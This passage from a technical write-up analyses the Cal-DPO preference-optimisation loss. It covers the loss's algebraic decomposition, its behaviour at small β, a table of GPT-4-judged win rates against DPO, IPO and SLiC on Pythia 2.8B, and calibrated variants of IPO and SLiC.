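L = −log σ(ρ) + (log u_w − 1/(2β))² + (log u_l + 1/(2β))²

The two squared terms can be rewritten as

½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(log u_w + log u_l)²

The first part is an IPO loss with a target of 1/β. The second penalises making both responses more likely or both less likely, which no loss on ρ alone can do. At β = 0.1, the squared terms add up to zero for policy A and 162 for policy B.

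This protection weakens as β falls. Xiao and colleagues report using β = 0.001 in their experiments, which sets targets of +500 and −500 nats. A response with a log-probability of −100 can gain at most 100 nats, so it can't reach the +500 target. Under policy B, the squared terms would push the chosen response up only about 4 per cent harder than they push the rejected one down. Chosen responses nevertheless became more likely throughout their Cal-DPO runs and less likely under DPO. The formula doesn't fully explain this difference.

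The table compares methods on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the average of two win rates judged by GPT-4, one against the starting model's responses and one against the chosen responses.

| Method | Reddit summaries (%) | Anthropic dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| IPO | 64.3 | 59.2 |
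| SLiC | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5 | 69.1 |

Supporting the chosen response was not enough to improve the answers, since the simple likelihood term lowered both scores and DPO-Positive lowered one. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 28.1 to 21.8, while Cal-DPO raised it from 28.1 to 34.9. SLiC reached 33.7 without calibration, so most of Cal-DPO's gain doesn't require it.

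Xiao and colleagues did not measure entropy or variety. The evidence on how likelihood terms affect entropy comes from the runs by Shi and colleagues, where such a term did not prevent the late fall in entropy. Likelihood terms also act only on responses in the dataset. Liu and colleagues' SPO method instead adds a KL term over the model's whole output distribution to prevent unwanted shifts outside the preference data.

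Cal-DPO is the only one of these new regularisers that its developers also tried with squared and hinge losses. Xiao and colleagues added its two calibration terms to IPO and to a hinge on ρ, giving Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC. Their chart for Anthropic's dialogue data shows that both improved on the original methods.

Calibration also raises the margin at which IPO settles from 1/(2β) to 2/(3β) (6.7 nats for β = 0.1), because the calibration terms are smallest at 1/β. In Cal-SLiC, the hinge loss is zero above a margin of 1/β, but the calibration terms pull larger margins back, as IPO does beyond its own target. Measuring Cal-SLiC's entropy would therefore not isolate the effect of a hinge.
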